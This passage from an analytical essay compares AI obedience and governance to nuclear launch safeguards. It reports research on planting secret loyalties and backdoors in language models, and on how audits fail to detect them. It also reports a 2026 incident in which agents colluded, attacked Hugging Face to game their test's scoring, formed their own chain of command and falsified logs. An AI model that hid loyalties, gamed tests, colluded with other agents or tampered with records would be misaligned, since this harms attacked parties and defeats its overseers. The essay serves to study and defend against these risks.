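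Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose five crews can each vote for a launch, any two votes are enough, and each crew independently has an even chance of refusing an unlawful order by doing nothing. The missiles stay in the ground only if no more than one crew complies, and the chance of that is

0.5⁵ + 5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 19 percent.

If training cuts each crew's chance of refusing to 10 percent, the chance of stopping the launch falls to about 1 in 2,000. The spare crews are there to fire if an attack kills the others, but they can also fire if the others refuse. Crews who used their power to inhibit a launch would be more likely to stop it than crews who did nothing, but they would be acting against a message that had passed every check.

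Refusal is more useful close to the president, where fewer people handle the order and they know more about the circumstances. The president needs other people to carry out a nuclear attack, but he does not need his advisers' consent, so their opposition stops nothing unless the officers who transmit the order also refuse. *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, a paper on the Air University website, is therefore too reassuring when it argues that a president cannot physically carry out an attack if his advisers oppose it.

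The possibility of refusal may also deter criminal orders, since a president who doubts that officers would obey one has a reason not to give it.

### A workforce with one loyalty

Forethought extends this point from nuclear crews to governments in general. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, leak or work slowly. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one leader, who would then need far fewer human supporters to seize or keep power.

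Military robots could end up obeying illegal orders without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority, so when the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

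O'Keefe et al. use the term "henchman" for an AI agent that obeys the law only when breaking it might get its principal, the person it serves, into trouble. A human official who breaks the law for a superior may go to prison, and that threat restrains many people who lack strong principles. Prison does not deter an AI agent, so its makers would have to design some other restraint.

In one hypothetical example set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey. Some judges and scholars read a 2024 Supreme Court decision as protecting a president from prosecution for such an order. Others dispute this reading, but a president who accepted it might see her subordinates' refusal as the only obstacle.

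The danger depends on how much of the chain of command AI replaces. A head of state with AI advisers and human soldiers would still need the soldiers to obey. Forethought also expects pressure to make military AI systems follow the law, because people will examine them closely before using them. Those people would find a loyalty written into a system's specification, but could miss a secret one.

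Secret loyalties are deliberate. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow ones, in which a password triggers one fixed act, from broad ones, in which the model looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation. Grok 4, a model from the AI company xAI, came close to this in July 2025, when it consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, who runs the company, before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended, so the case does not meet the definition, but it shows that a widely used model can favor one person without telling its users.

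*AI Integrity* (2026) lists hostile states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems with aims of their own among those that might want to plant such a loyalty. Terrorists would probably be limited to contaminating public training data, while insiders can reach the training systems directly. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them was running military equipment.

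### Planting a hidden loyalty and finding it

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether this can be done on a small scale. They used three versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They trained each to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help a particular politician. The model was supposed to behave normally in all other conversations.

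The training set had about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others, it refused when the politician was different or the user lacked the extreme views. These counterexamples taught it to keep the loyalty narrow. In new test conversations with the right politician and the right kind of user, each model showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. With a different politician, it did so at most once in 100 conversations.

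Lamerton and Roger then acted as the auditor, using black-box methods, in which the auditor can question the model but not look inside it. Among other techniques, they asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the first words of its answer, and had it write both sides of a conversation. These fixed tests exposed the loyalty only when the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and knowing what kind of user would trigger it was not enough. Even with the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17 percent, and most were much lower.

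Each of these figures rests on only 30 responses. A technique that worked 10 percent of the time would produce no successes in 30 independent tries about 4 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of the techniques usually works, but it cannot rule out that one works occasionally.

An auditor could test every likely beneficiary in every likely situation. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations, and it would still miss a beneficiary whom nobody suspected.

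Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and asked another AI model to rate 100 random samples for signs of trouble. When 12.5 percent of the data was harmful, the model gave its highest rating to seven samples, five of which were harmful. When about 3 percent was harmful, it gave that rating to three samples, one of which was harmful. Even one correct warning could start an investigation. But 100 samples from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 harmful ones, so the model gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.

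This method also assumes that the auditor sees the data the developer actually used. An executive who controlled the training could supply a clean version instead. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that some techniques can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless. A custodian of the weights would therefore need a reliable record of how they were trained, as well as a list of copies.

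Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58 percent using the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue.

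Results varied widely around the average, depending on how the models had been trained. The best tool raised success above 80 percent on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The improvement largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confession. Lamerton and Roger had suggested that looking inside a model might reveal what questioning missed. In *AuditBench*, tools that look inside models helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools.

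These experiments do not show whether a determined government would beat a first-rate audit team. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger trained into their model was crude and often did not appear in conversations unlike those in the training set. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small 2025 model, as their investigator, and a stronger one might do better. An attacker could also use stronger AI. At present it is reasonable to treat a clean audit as weak evidence that a model is loyal, and to put more effort into controlling who can train it.

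Monitors need the same protection. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a hidden weakness in a safety filter. It recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from a different source. It also advises AI developers to control access to model training for executives as well as staff.

### Three rules for obedience

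Even if an AGI has no hidden loyalty, a government has to decide whom the AGI should obey and when it should refuse. The three rules below are simplified, and a real system might combine them.

| Rule | Cost on the always side | What it still allows | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey anyone with valid credentials | Very low while the credentials work | Unlawful orders from officials, and any order from a thief with their credentials | Whoever issues the credentials and sets their limits |
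| Obey only lawful orders | Wrong refusals, and delays in doubtful cases | Harmful orders that are legal, or that look legal because the facts are false | Legislatures and courts, though someone must decide how the AGI interprets them |
| Refuse a short list of acts, whoever asks | Few wrong refusals, but a ban may block a justified act in a rare emergency | Everything not on the list, and forbidden projects split into innocent-looking tasks | The developer, unless a law or contract sets the list |

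The first rule is closest to a permissive action link, which opens for anyone with the code. It makes the AGI dependable and easy to test. But it is the worst possible answer to Hering's question, because the AGI would obey without asking it.

O'Keefe et al. favor the second. They compare an AI agent to a human employee, who generally must obey instructions, but only lawful ones. They would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation. The duties matter most in government, where it can already be hard to hold anyone responsible. In one of their examples, a prison is run by an AI that unlawfully withholds a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner may be left with nobody to sue.

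O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to use the law instead of a list of moral principles. Unlike a company's view of ethics, the law is made by elected legislatures and written down in recognized places, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

The loss on the always side depends on how well the AGI understands the law. If it had to ask a human lawyer about every doubtful order, it would lose much of its speed. O'Keefe et al. expect AI to do most of this reasoning itself. In an early test, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82 percent of the time but recalled them correctly only 59 percent. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had earned several A+ grades on law school exams. But an exam supplies the facts, while an official who wants the AGI to do something illegal can lie about them. An AGI with access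 to other records could check his story far better than a missile crew could, unless he also controlled those records.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals could matter in an emergency. Suppose that restoring a power grid takes 200 separate orders, and that the AGI wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If a shorter list of bans reduced the rate to one in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.2 percent. These rates are invented, and a person could correct many refusals quickly. But an AGI that strictly followed every minor rule might also stop a repair for breaking a data-protection law that nobody enforces in a blackout. Workshop participants doubted that AI should obey every law perfectly, partly because people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support.

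Someone also has to settle what the law means. The AGI might predict how a court would rule, but courts have never decided some of the most important questions, such as whether Congress can limit a president's first use of nuclear weapons. If the AGI had to accept the opinion of the president's own lawyers, the second rule could become much like the first. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" has the same ambiguity, because it leaves open who judges whether a use is lawful.

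The third rule avoids most of these disputes by covering less. Forethought recommends, for example, that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. A legitimate official would rarely need either, so the ban should seldom block legitimate work. It would also be easier to test than obedience to every law. But an official could still divide a power grab into ordinary requests that the ban doesn't cover.

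Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were a short list of this kind. If Congress wrote and published such a list, that would partly answer the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier should not have a veto. The list would also be slower to change, which would make it harder for a president to remove an item but would also delay the correction of any mistakes.

The rules work best in layers. The AGI would first check credentials, then refuse anything on the list of prohibited actions, and then consider whether the order was lawful. If it was unsure, it could refer the order to people outside the requesting official's chain of command, with a faster route for emergencies. Anyone who could retrain the AGI could remove all three layers, so the officials it restrains should not have sole control of its training.

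O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them power. The condition is sensible, but the audits described above suggest that nobody could yet verify it with much confidence. A model that refused every illegal order in testing might still obey one person's.

### When nobody gave the order

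All three rules concern orders from people. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company although nobody had told them to.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately. Each had instructions to break into a practice target in one particular way, but the test's designers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, found a channel to communicate through, and began to work together.

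About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the channel. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI told METR that most of the agents ran on a research model it did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

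The agents also developed something like a chain of command. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some of those passed parts of it on. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they might have accepted the work because they had earlier been trained to cooperate with other agents, but METR did not investigate this. A rule that agents take tasks only from holders of valid credentials might have limited how far the cheating spread, but it would not have stopped the first agents, which began to cheat before anyone asked them to.

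The second and third rules would both have forbidden the attack, since breaking into a company's computers is illegal and would belong on almost any short list of forbidden actions. But the agents already had clear instructions about which methods they could use, and they worked hard to get around those instructions. Another written rule helps only if training makes the model follow it more reliably than it followed the earlier instructions.

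The *Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that declined to take part and called the activity malicious. Its refusal did not stop the others. A missile crew that refuses also cannot prevent a launch if enough other crews comply, but crews are different people with different consciences. Copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy joins an attack, others probably will too. A government should not treat approval by a second copy as an independent check.

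Much about the incident remains uncertain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but there were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they gave a misleading picture. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries falsified by the attacking agents, although all the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI reported separately that agents broke into some of its own infrastructure in the following days, but METR did not examine those break-ins. An AGI's logs would therefore have to be kept where it could not tamper with them.

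Nuclear engineers never had to design for this. A stronglink can fail in a fire, but the fire does not study the switch, try another route and tell other fires what it learned. Suppose that a barrier has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time an agent tries to get past it. If 1,200 agents each make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 91 percent.

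The true chance could be higher, because agents that share their results can avoid repeating one another's mistakes. An AGI may itself look for a way through its lock, whereas the intelligent opponents that a permissive action link faces are outside the weapon.

If a government found this fault in an AGI that already ran its power grid or its defenses against hackers, it would have to either keep using a system that might exceed its orders or do without that system's help.
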